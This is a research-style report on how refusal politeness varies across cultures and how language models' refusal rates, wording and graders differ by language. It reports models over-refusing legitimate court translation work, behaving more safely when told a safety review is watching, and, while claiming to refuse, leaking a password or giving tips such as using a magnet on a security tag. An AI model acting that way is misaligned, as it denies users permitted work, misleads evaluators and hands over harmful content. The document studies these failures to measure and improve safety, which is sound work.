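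The Chinese results similarly count against a common East Asian style. In 1996 Liao and Bresnahan compared how 570 Chinese and 516 American undergraduates refused six requests. The Americans used significantly more strategies than the Chinese, whereas the Americans in Yasui's study used fewer than the Japanese. According to Verzella and Tommaso, Liao and Bresnahan explained that the Chinese students kept their refusals short to end an awkward exchange quickly. The students also avoided openings like "I'd like to" for fear of then having to comply. A model that learned to refuse at length in Japanese and did the same in Chinese could therefore be less polite by Chinese standards.

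Studies disagree on whether Arabic speakers refuse less directly than Americans. *Socio-Pragmatic Variation in Everyday English and Cairene Arabic Refusal Conversations* (2021) found that speakers in Cairo and the United States used similar formulas about equally often, and that the Cairenes were more direct with people of equal status. In a 2014 role-play study by Morkus, described by Verzella and Tommaso, Egyptians were less direct than Americans, especially when the two speakers differed in status. Some Egyptians, but no Americans, softened refusals by invoking God or quoting a proverb. *An Intercultural Study of Refusal Strategies* (Huwari, Al-Khasawneh and colleagues, 2023) found that Jordanians and Americans both preferred indirect strategies, although the Americans rejected requests directly more often.

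Other studies found that people from different backgrounds refused in much the same way. Sadler and Eröz gave the 1990 questionnaire to ten speakers each of American English, Lao and Turkish. Excuses were the most common formula in all three groups, and nobody wrote "I refuse". Al-Kahtani gave it to ten Americans, ten Arabs and ten Japanese. When they refused a boss's or a classmate's request, all three groups typically expressed regret and then gave an excuse. They differed more when refusing invitations and suggestions. When a friend recommended a diet, most of the Americans and Arabs declined directly, while the Japanese only explained why they would not follow it.

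The similarity in these two studies may be misleading, because everyone wrote in English and many participants had learned polite English phrases in class. Each group also had only ten people, too few to rule out moderate differences. The studies can't show how a Lao speaker refuses in Lao, which a developer would need to know.

### Results that change with the questionnaire

The Japanese have long had a reputation for indirectness. In 1974 Keiko Ueda listed 16 ways to avoid saying no in Japan, including silence, lying and walking away. Rose (1996), in *American English, Japanese, and Directness*, argues that such accounts exaggerate a difference of degree. Japanese has expressions for people who are too vague, such as *ocha o nigosu*, "to make the tea muddy", which suggests that vagueness isn't always welcome.

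Rose's main evidence concerns requests rather than refusals. In earlier studies, Rose gave Japanese and American participants the same situations in two formats. When participants wrote their own words, the Japanese were more direct than the Americans. When they chose from a list, the Japanese switched to hinting or making no request at all.

This is likely because a blank prompts people to write something, even if they would have kept quiet in real life. If so, the refusal questionnaires have a similar weakness, because they leave a blank and require a refusal. They would record a refusal from a Japanese employee who in practice would have said nothing and stayed late. But the multiple-choice version isn't necessarily more accurate, since a list can suggest polite options people wouldn't have thought of.

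How direct Japanese speakers are also depends on whom they are addressing. In data that Rose collected with Reiko Ono from 36 students at a women's college in Kobe, 89% would ask a younger sister for the television remote with a direct request, such as "Pass the remote." The students did not prefer direct requests when addressing anyone of higher status. Spees (1994) found in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Indirectness* that 30 Japanese women students in Hawaii were no more indirect than 30 American women when making requests or complaints to equals, and were more direct in most of the situations. Neither study covers refusals, but both are evidence that a language has no single level of directness that a model could adopt for every user.

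Questionnaires of any format have other limits. Verzella and Tommaso point out that people filling in a form have plenty of time and nobody in front of them to offend. *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* warns that self-report questionnaires often fail to reflect what people do, and uses recordings of everyday conversations instead. A single blank also leaves room for only one turn, whereas the women in Ebsworth and Kodama's role-plays needed several to settle a refusal. *A comparative study of Korean and Chinese learners' strategy use* argues that researchers should study requests and refusals together, because each speaker adjusts to the other.

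Written answers may still resemble a chatbot's refusals more closely than face-to-face conversation does, because a model also writes its refusals and cannot soften them with a wince or a pause. The questionnaires show what people consider appropriate in writing, which is useful to a developer even if they would say something else aloud.

### Does one theory of politeness fit everyone?

Developers cannot collect refusals for every language and situation, so a theory that predicted them would be useful. Brown and Levinson offered one, in which the weight of a threat to someone's face, or public self-image, depends on the social distance between the speakers, their relative power and the size of the imposition. Verzella and Tommaso summarise criticism from scholars from Japan and China, including Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide in 1989 and Yueguo Gu in 1990. They objected that the theory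 assumes that individuals protect their own goals and freedom, while politeness in their societies has more to do with a person's place in a group.

Yasui's results partly support each side. The Japanese students' use of honorifics followed rank almost perfectly, as one would expect if they were recognising their place. But they also chose among apologies, excuses and alternatives, as the Americans did, and rank did not affect those choices in the way Brown and Levinson's formula predicts. Song found no effect of imposition. Together, these results give a developer little reason to trust the formula's detailed predictions.

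Customs around food raise another difficulty for the theory. Sadler and Eröz note that in some cultures a guest politely declines twice and accepts the third offer. An American host who stops after two offers leaves the guest hungry. Verzella and Tommaso describe a similar custom in southern Italy, where hosts repeat the offer more and more insistently until the guests give in. If everyone valued freedom from imposition above all, such insistence would be rude. The Italian example suggests that the theory's problem isn't limited to Asian societies.

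The critics Cliff Goddard and Anna Wierzbicka went further. They proposed dropping terms such as "face", "distance" and "indirectness" because, they argued, these English concepts distort descriptions of other cultures. They would instead describe each culture's customs using simple meanings that they believe all languages share.

The linguist Geoffrey Leech replied in 2007 that a completely relativist position conflicts with research showing common patterns, and that the differences between East and West are not an absolute divide. Verzella and Tommaso agree. Recordings of everyday life analyzed in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* provide some support. When someone nearby needed immediate help, people complied about seven times as often as they declined, and this preference held across the cultures studied. Speakers of Murrinhpatha,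 in northern Australia, were more tolerant of ignored requests.

The recordings suggest that refusals are uncommon almost everywhere, which would explain why so many languages have ways to soften them. They do not show that people soften refusals for the same reasons or by the same amount. Across languages, people usually seem to give a reason when they refuse and seldom say only "no". A developer could start from that basic pattern in an unfamiliar language, but would need to learn the rest from local speakers.

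### What rank does a chatbot have?

A developer who accepts that Japanese speakers refuse superiors and subordinates differently still has to decide which of these a user resembles. In the studies, people answered bosses, friends, students and cleaners, and a user is none of these to a model. A model follows orders as a subordinate would, but people also consult it about law and medicine as they would an expert.

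How softly a model should refuse a request for a classmate's address depends on whether it is a servant or an expert. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 1 to 5, the distance between the user and the model and the seriousness of the refusal are both 3. If the model is a servant, the user has great power over it (P = 5), and the weight is 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. If it is an expert, the user has little power over it (P = 1), and the weight is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. The servant's refusal should therefore be much softer than the expert's.

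In Takahashi and Beebe's data, Japanese participants declining a boss's party invitation typically began with a positive opinion or an apology, gave an excuse, and finished with avoidance or another apology. A model in the servant's position might therefore write, "I am terribly sorry. A home address is a private matter, so that would be a little..." and leave the sentence unfinished. Spees describes how a Japanese speaker can use *chotto*, "a little", in this way to turn down a game of golf without saying no.

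When Japanese participants played a bookshop owner refusing an employee a raise, they began with sympathy or a positive opinion, gave an excuse, and then said that they couldn't do it. A model in an expert's position might write, "I understand that you would like to get back in touch. But giving out a private address could put your classmate in danger, so I can't look it up." A model in a servant's position might instead apologise and leave the refusal unsaid. A Japanese user could find the servant's wording evasive from an expert, or the expert's wording presumptuous from a servant.

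The same uncertainty matters less in English. The Americans began with a positive opinion, regret and an excuse whether they were refusing the boss or the employee. The main difference was that they ended with "I can't" when refusing the employee. A developer who tested refusals only in English might never notice that the model's rank was undecided. The comparison is rough, because the boss was inviting them to a party while the employee was requesting a raise. Yasui also found that higher rank does not always bring more softening.

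Closeness mattered more than rank to the Americans in the 1990 study, but a user's closeness to a model is just as uncertain. Someone who has discussed their divorce with a model every evening for a month may feel that it owes them the kind of explanation a friend would give, while a stranger who types one question may want a single sentence.

The excuses also transfer poorly to a model. Excuses are the most common formula in most of these studies, and they are usually personal, such as theatre tickets, a headache or a daughter to collect. A model would be lying if it claimed any of these, and it would mislead the user if it promised to think the matter over with no intention of coming back to it. It can honestly offer an alternative or a principle, such as "I don't give out private addresses." One of Sadler and Eröz's American interviewees thought citing a principle was too direct to be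 polite. The Americans in Al-Kahtani's study did cite principles, most often when they played a language teacher turning down a student's suggestion. If that pattern holds more widely, the most honest refusal available to a model is one that people expect from someone of higher rank.

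## Whether gaps in refusal rates come from culture or from uneven training

The questionnaire studies mostly measured how people refuse, not how often. Models' refusal rates also differ between languages. A model may have learned the norms of each language's speakers from the text they wrote, and someone who favours adapting to local culture could defend a gap that arose this way. But the gap may instead exist because the developer gave the model more thorough refusal training in some languages than in others, which hardly anyone would defend.

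Comparing models helps to tell these explanations apart. Kannada speakers have the same norms whichever company's model they use, so if those norms caused the gap between English and Kannada, different models' refusal rates should shift in the same direction when a user switches to Kannada. If training caused the gap, the direction should vary from model to model. Speakers' norms can't explain every shift if some models refuse more in Kannada and others refuse less, but a shift in the same direction is harder to interpret because the models may only share a weakness. For example, every developer has little text in Somali, and most safety training is in English.

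### Two models in ten languages

Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science jointly tested two publicly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore's institute ran up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. An AI grader and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and the human judgment was final when they disagreed. Some prompts were harmless, and a helpful answer to one of those counted as acceptable, so the share of acceptable responses is different from a refusal rate.

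On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, generally lagged slightly behind English, but all stayed within roughly 10–15% of it.

Privacy was an exception, with both models doing worse in English than in other languages, by about 8% and 14% compared with the best of them. English responses often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway, so someone trying to find a classmate's address might have had more success asking in English than in Japanese. Both models showed the same pattern, as expected if the cause is cultural, though comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference.

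In Swahili, however, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, far more than the 11 points between their overall averages. Swahili norms can't explain that difference, because both models received the same prompts from the same imagined speakers.

The rates were similar in English and Cantonese, but the model's decisions differed on some prompts. Cases where only the English answer was acceptable were about as common as cases where only the Cantonese answer was.

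The figures are rough because the institutes based them on a single run per language and had few annotators for most languages. The AI grader's ratings also differed from the humans' on 18.9% of Japanese responses, the highest rate for any language.

### When a model can barely speak the language

Some gaps in refusal rates have more to do with a model's fluency in a language than with refusing. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, with translations that a native speaker had checked. The table shows how many requests got each type of response. "Refused" means the model openly declined, redirected the user or gave only a warning.

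| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

All four models refused much less often in Somali. Culture could explain that, but not most of the unclear responses in the last column, which drifted off topic, switched to another language or repeated fragments. The gap also depends heavily on how refusal is defined. If every response that fails to deliver the harmful content counts, Llama's Somali rate rises from 7% to 88%. Qwen's is 96%, the same as in English, and Aya's is also 96%, higher than in English.

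Dahir then tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma did best, staying on topic in 62% of its answers, compared with 6% for Llama and none for Qwen. Aya refused 34% of the requests. Gemma was also the only model that wrote coherent Somali passages in answer to harmful requests, which it did nine times. The other three were mostly harmless because they were incoherent, and that protection will disappear as models learn more Somali unless they also learn to refuse in it.

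### Opposite shifts in the same language

Larger commercial models can hold a conversation in Swahili, so their refusals are a better test. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups in both English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

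The researchers call these prompts neutral and the refusals false alarms, which is debatable because 104 of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and it is hard to finish a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" without generalising about a race. But if refusing was right in English, it was also right in Swahili. GPT-5.2's completions about race contained stereotypes 39.2% of the time in English and 51.2% in Swahili, and the missing refusals may account for part of that increase. Native speakers found errors in the machine-translated Swahili that may have obscured some group names. Still, the researchers' explanation that GPT-5.2 had learned to react to certain English words is plausible. Piper's models also refused borderline questions most often in English.

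Swahili had the opposite effect on an older OpenAI model. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions that doctors and other medical experts checked in nine languages, GPT-4o outright refused 1.5% of the open-ended questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. For culture to explain both Swahili results, Swahili speakers would have to be relaxed about race and strict about medicine. Those norms would also have to affect OpenAI's models but not Google's, which refused nothing in either study.

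The clearest reversal comes from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. The table compares the percentage of requests each model refused in English and in Kannada, a language of southern India.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Kannada | Harmless, English | Harmless, Kannada |
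|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 93.0% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 65.8% | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Switching from English to Kannada raised Gemma's refusals of harmful requests by 21 points and lowered Qwen3's by 17. These opposite shifts almost disappear in the average across all four models and all five Indian languages, where the refusal rate was only about three points below the English rate. Sarvam-M, a Mistral model with further training for Indian languages, changed least in Kannada, as we would expect if uneven training causes the gaps.

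All four models refused more harmless requests in every Indian language than in English. Partial understanding of the requests is a likelier cause than stricter local norms, since it is hard to see why Kannada speakers would want a model to turn down ordinary requests. The AI grader also counted any response without substantive help as a refusal, so confused answers could have counted as refusals. Gemma seems to have become more cautious about everything in Kannada. Qwen3 refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart.

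*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) separates the language a model reads from the language it writes. Clerks at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court use models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues took 100 disturbing passages from public rulings, prepared each in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five models to translate or summarise them. Every refusal was an over-refusal because this is legitimate work for the court.

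Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French but only 1.9% of requests to translate into German. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, refused most often when writing Italian (9.0%) and least often when writing English (4.4%). If French speakers' sensibilities explained Llama's refusals, GPT-OSS should also have refused most often in French. Three other models almost never refused, but two added content warnings, mostly in English. Gemma 4 attached a warning to 41.2% of its English translations and 20–23% of those in other languages.

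Llama and GPT-OSS were also more likely to refuse when the clerk's instruction was in the language of the ruling than when it was in the language of the requested output. The passage was the same either way, so a specification that tied refusals to "the language of the conversation" would have to define which language that is. Repeating a request could also change the answer, and about 27% of the variation in refusals and warnings came from chance.

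### Separating the model from the language

Exam designers face a similar problem when they try to tell a weak student from a hard paper, and they use a method called item response theory. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied it to 315 prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, made up of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at various settings for randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. The model for the chance of a safe response is:

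P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the AI model's general robustness.
- δ is how much more or less robust that AI model is in this language than in English.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt for every AI model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.

The factor α measures how sharply a prompt separates robust models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so if α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 1, the chance of a safe response is σ(1), or about 73%. If Bengali adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 0.7 to this one, the difficulty rises to 2 and the chance falls to 50%, provided δ stays at zero. For a model with the same θ but a δ of +1 in Bengali, the chance would be 73% again.

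A norm that Bengali speakers share should affect all models alike, so it would appear in γ, or in τ if it concerned only some requests. Differences between companies' training appear in δ. A shortage of Bengali text that all companies share would also appear in γ, so a large γ would not prove that culture was responsible.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were generally safer in English than in other languages, while xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's model were safer outside English. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension explained only about 2% of the responses that the researchers checked, so Grok was not simply failing to understand the prompts.

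The figure of 22 overstates the number of independent results, because it can count one model four times, at four different settings. On a second set of prompts, 22 configurations again did worst in English, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight of OpenAI's had joined it. A model's weakest language therefore depends partly on the choice of prompts, though the result still counts against the assumption that English is always the safest.

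The best evidence for culture comes from τ. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, although some errors were serious, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American racial slurs or institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the speaker's culture than in English. Because these 30 prompts were outliers, they can't be used to estimate how common such mismatches are. The evidence also concerns whether a model recognises a harmful request, which depends on local knowledge. It gives no reason to think that Thai speakers want the model to grant one.

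### Korean and Japanese

One pattern does look like a shared shift. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, put 572 harmful requests to three small models in 14 languages. All three complied most often in Yoruba, a West African language with little training text, followed by Korean and then Japanese. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 29.2% of requests in Korean and 25.0% in Japanese, compared with 1.9% in English. Gemma-2-9B complied with 7.9%, 5.4% and 0.4%, respectively.

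Korean and Japanese have plenty of text, so scarcity is not an obvious explanation for the gap. Yasui's Japanese students were less inclined than the Americans to agree to a request, which weakens the case for attributing the gap to a Korean and Japanese dislike of saying no. The gap may also come from the grading, because the researchers translated the responses into English for an automatic grader, which could have mistaken a softly worded refusal for help. Nobody has ruled out a cultural influence, and native speakers would have to read the responses to settle the matter.

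Wang and colleagues also found that a model's refusals appear to depend on an internal representation shared across languages, though models often distinguish harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

### Training a gap in and out

If a model uses the same mechanism to refuse in every language, training it to refuse in English might be enough to make it refuse in the others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request is paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They took two Llama models that had lost most of their tendency to refuse and retrained them to refuse, using different combinations of languages. The table shows how often the larger model, Llama-70B, still gave unsafe answers afterwards.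 The low-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Training examples | Unsafe answers, high-resource languages | Unsafe answers, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.17% | 0.77% |

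Training in English alone greatly reduced unsafe answers in the low-resource languages, from a starting rate of 68.69%. But it left a gap that training in all 12 languages almost closed. In Slovenian, 19.8% of answers were unsafe after English-only training, compared with 1.47% after training in all 12 languages. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so the amount of training may explain some of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because training on six times as many examples in the high-resource languages still left 5.18% of answers unsafe.

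The results for the smaller model, Llama-8B, seem to contradict this. It gave unsafe answers 2.52% of the time after English-only training and 3.52% after balanced training. However, English-only training also made it far more likely to answer in the wrong language, particularly when prompted in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian, and a safe answer avoids harm but doesn't help a user who can't read it.

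The most telling experiment trained the smaller model in one language at a time. After training in English, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.94% of English requests and 6.16% of Latvian ones. After training in Latvian, the rates were 35% for English and 8.07% for Latvian, which made English the least safe of the 12 languages and Latvian the safest. The norms of English and Latvian speakers had not changed, so the choice of training language was enough to reverse the gap. A reversal like Grok's could arise this way, though the experiment doesn't show that xAI's training caused it.

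A developer that finds a gap in refusal rates should therefore suspect its training first. To justify the gap by local culture, the developer would need evidence that speakers want it, and none of these studies provides any. The experiments suggest that a developer can close much of the gap by training on more refusals in the weaker languages.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS already made nearly the same decisions in all 12 languages, giving unsafe answers at most 2% of the time in each. But when it refused, it almost always used the same English sentence, whatever language the user had written in.

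### How large the gaps are in recent frontier models

For leading commercial models, the available figures suggest small gaps between languages in over-refusal but leave more doubt about gaps in how models handle harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and combines their results into one figure for each test. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 96.65% of harmful requests and refused 0.59% of harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.94% and 0.01%. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, which had scored 97.46% and 0.35%.

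These averages limit how large the gaps between languages can be. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, Fable 5's over-refusal rate could be at most 0.07% in any one of them, so a user's choice of language would hardly affect it. The limit is much looser for harmful requests. Sonnet 5 failed on 3.35% of them, which could mean 3.35% in every language, or about 23% in one language and none in the other six. Both extremes are unlikely, but only separate results for each language could show the actual rates. The seven languages don't include Swahili, Somali or Kannada.

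*HealMed* gives results by language, though only for medical questions. GPT-5.4 refused one question out of 400 in Portuguese, one in Japanese and none in the other seven languages, including Swahili and Zulu, where GPT-4o had over-refused. Gemini 3 Flash refused no questions in any language. GPT-5.4's answers also scored about as well in lower-resource languages as in higher-resource ones, so it was not replacing refusals with poor answers.

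Other commercial models still had large gaps between languages on harmful requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that the eight Grok configurations that answered without reasoning first gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

Even separate results for each language could make protection look more equal than it is. Garg and colleagues mainly studied whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. When they added a note saying that a safety review was scoring the responses, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which erased the small average gap between them. The four models were mid-sized and not at the frontier, but Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions the possibility of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects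 on its behaviour so far. If a frontier model reacted as those four did, its developer could measure equal refusal rates in Hindi and English while Hindi speakers still got weaker protection in everyday use.

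## Whether a softer refusal is still understood as a refusal

Equal refusal rates across languages don't help a user who can't tell that the model has refused. A developer that keeps the decision the same in every language but adapts the wording to local custom assumes that users will still recognise a softer refusal. Researchers have studied models' English refusals in some detail, but there is little evidence on other languages, and hardly anyone has asked users what they understood.

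### How models word refusals in English

In a study from August 2026, Li and colleagues coded models' refusals for the features that linguists look for in human refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts in English, covering 14 categories of harm, to 12 models. They ran four of the models both with and without extended reasoning, so they count 16 models in total. About a third of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from a safety benchmark.

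For each of the 3,200 responses, they first recorded whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. If it did not comply, they recorded its main reason: its own inability, its developer's rules, ethics, or none. They then coded the refusal as explicit or implicit and noted which of 11 other features it had, such as an apology, a hedge or an offered alternative. An explicit refusal directly negates the requested action, as in "I can't help with that." Implicit refusals include some that leave the user to infer the answer and others that hardly anyone would misunderstand, such as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it."

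Two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses. They agreed on every decision and every reason, and nearly always on the wording, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. It matched the humans' final labels on 95% of the decisions, 94% of the reasons and 97% of the apologies. It did worse on subtler features, such as whether a response steered the user towards a morally better course, where it matched only 81% of the time.

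The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit and 70% gave an ethical reason, while 23% gave no reason. GPT-5.5 found no hedged refusals, such as "I may not be able to do it". Among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from over 90% in models from early 2024 to 0–4% in those from early 2026. Among other developers' models, Grok 4.20 apologised in 25% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, but the two Llama models never did.

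People refuse less bluntly than this, at least in questionnaires. But the comparison doesn't show that models are too direct, because the Americans in Takahashi and Beebe's study were turning down bosses and friends, not strangers who wanted help with a violent crime.

Models do soften their refusals in other ways. They offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided a substitute, such as safer information, in 39%. But most models told the user that the request was wrong in more than half of their refusals. They did so about 40% of the time even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm. Some expressions of concern may also offend. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended a mental health professional for anyone having thoughts of harming others. The coding counts this as empathy, though the user could easily take it as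 an accusation. Li and colleagues did not ask users how any of the refusals came across.

Their results also can't show how the same models refuse in other languages. In Yasui's study, Japanese students were much more likely than Americans to begin a refusal with an apology. If models have stopped apologising in Japanese too, they may now sound brusque to Japanese users.

### Indirect refusals in other languages

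The main evidence on other languages comes from a joint test of only two models by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the summary, refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejection, which speakers would find impolite. The chapters on individual languages vary widely in how well they support this claim.

The Farsi chapter best supports the concern that a softer refusal may not be understood as a refusal. English refusals began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones often began with an explanation and sometimes never stated the refusal. When asked about creating malware, one model told the English user that this was unethical and described ethical software development instead. In Farsi, it gave general information about software development and didn't mention malware. The chapter suggests that the model may have picked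 up Farsi speakers' dislike of outright refusals. Limited fluency could also be the cause, since both models' Farsi was sometimes clumsy and occasionally incomprehensible.

The same team found two kinds of implicit refusal in Cantonese. The model either described legal alternatives in detail without confronting the user or advised the user not to go ahead. But the two models rarely replied fully in Cantonese. One answered entirely in English half the time, and both answered entirely in Mandarin more than 40% of the time, so these refusals are weak evidence about Cantonese manners.

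In the Korean chapter's example, a user complains that trademark law favours big companies. The English answer corrected the user's misconceptions, while the Korean one proposed legal aid for small creators. The user had not asked for anything harmful, so it is hard to call either answer a refusal.

The French chapter includes a direct refusal: "Je ne peux pas te donner de conseils juridiques" ("I can't give you legal advice"). The model addresses the user with the familiar *te* and then switches to the formal *vous* a few lines later, which doesn't suggest a good command of French politeness. But the French team found that refusals always came with a justification. The Japanese chapter doesn't discuss indirectness, and the one refusal it quotes is in Hindi.

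Few people judged these answers. Only one person assessed the Farsi responses, and the four Korean reviewers often disagreed. The teams also counted refusals differently. When a model pointed out that something was illegal and suggested a lawful method, the Mandarin team didn't count this as a refusal, while the Canadian team described similar answers in Cantonese as implicit refusals. Some of the apparent differences between languages may therefore come from the annotators. It's plausible that models refuse less directly in Farsi, but the joint test doesn't establish that they do so in the other three languages.

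### A softened no and a partial yes

A softened refusal still withholds what the user asked for. The joint test also produced answers that sounded like refusals but gave the user some of the harmful content. The table separates the wording of an answer from whether the model withheld the content.

| | Withholds the content | Gives some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| States a refusal | A French answer declines to explain how to exploit copyright loopholes and lists legal options | A French answer says it can't reveal the secret password, then adds that the password is not "Delta012", which it is |
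| Does not state a refusal | A Farsi answer to a request about malware discusses ordinary software development | A French answer warns that removing a shirt's security tag can be illegal, then suggests using a strong magnet |

Softening makes the Farsi answer less clear. The user may conclude that the model misunderstood, and rephrase the request several times before realising that the model won't help. Someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on computer security, never learns that there is an objection to answer.

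The answers in the right-hand column fail because the model chose to help, not because of their wording. This also happens in languages without a reputation for indirectness. One English answer warned that tracing a person's home from their IP address would breach their privacy, then outlined how to do it. A blunter tone wouldn't fix this, because a model can say "I can't" and help anyway, as some Malay answers did.

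Softening can still cause problems when it adds material to a refusal. When asked for secret information about the Ministry of Defence, a model refused in both English and Farsi, but the Farsi answer also recommended passing on such information through messaging apps like Telegram. A gentler tone can also weaken the model's message. When prompted about denying girls an education, the model strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said that girls could benefit from education and only hinted at disagreement. The human annotator accepted the Farsi answer under the test's rules but worried that it could reinforce the user's belief.

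### Automated judges miss refusals

Developers usually use another model to count refusals, and this judge can misclassify them too. In the joint test, the automated judge and human annotators disagreed 18.9% of the time in Japanese, but that figure is a poor measure of how well the judge recognizes polite refusals. Jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, produced the most disagreements in every non-English language in which the institutes used them. On those prompts, the judge had to assess whether the trick had worked, for example by getting the model to leak a password.

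The Japanese team's results are more useful because their 400 prompts, about crime, privacy and intellectual property, include no jailbreaks. Human annotators counted 376 refusals across the two models, a rate of 47%, but the judge missed 159 of them and put the rate at 27%. The judge also accepted 59 of the 111 answers that the humans found unacceptable. It made no errors in the other direction, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated both how often the models refused and how often they gave harmful answers.

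Japanese indirectness can't explain all of this. The team reports that 62% of the answers in this part of the test were in English, even though the prompts were in Japanese. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

The judge sometimes missed clear refusals. In Farsi, it detected them only at the beginning of a response, and often missed an explicit "I can't" in the middle. In Swahili, it missed an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A judge that checks for refusals at the beginning will undercount them in any language where people usually give the reason first.

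Better instructions for the judge might help. Li and colleagues gave theirs a long coding guide and 25 worked examples, and its judgments matched human ones far more often. But they tested it only on responses to English prompts, and a developer would need native speakers to write such examples for each language.

### What users notice and prefer

Automated judges don't show what people understand. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's responses. Each participant saw eight requests and imagined an innocent motive for half of them and a malicious one for the other half. The chatbot complied fully with four requests and refused the other four in different ways: flatly, with a reason, by offering related information instead, or by giving a vague answer that seemed cooperative without saying it was refusing. For example,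 it might answer a question about a chemical process vaguely by saying only that the process involves several reactions at varying temperatures.

The table shows how far each kind of refusal fell below full compliance on 7-point scales.

| Response | How far the chatbot seemed to comply | Satisfaction | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.39 | −2.68 | −1.10 |
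| Refusal with an alternative | −3.13 | −2.74 | −1.77 |
| Vague answer | −1.34 | −1.41 | −0.94 |

Participants found refusals more satisfying when they included a reason or an alternative, but still rated them as much less compliant than full answers. This suggests that a model can soften a refusal considerably without hiding it, as long as it says that it is refusing. Participants liked the vague answers best, but also thought they came much closer to complying. They rated the vague answers slightly more transparent than refusals with a reason, although the researchers had designed the vague answers to conceal that anything was missing.

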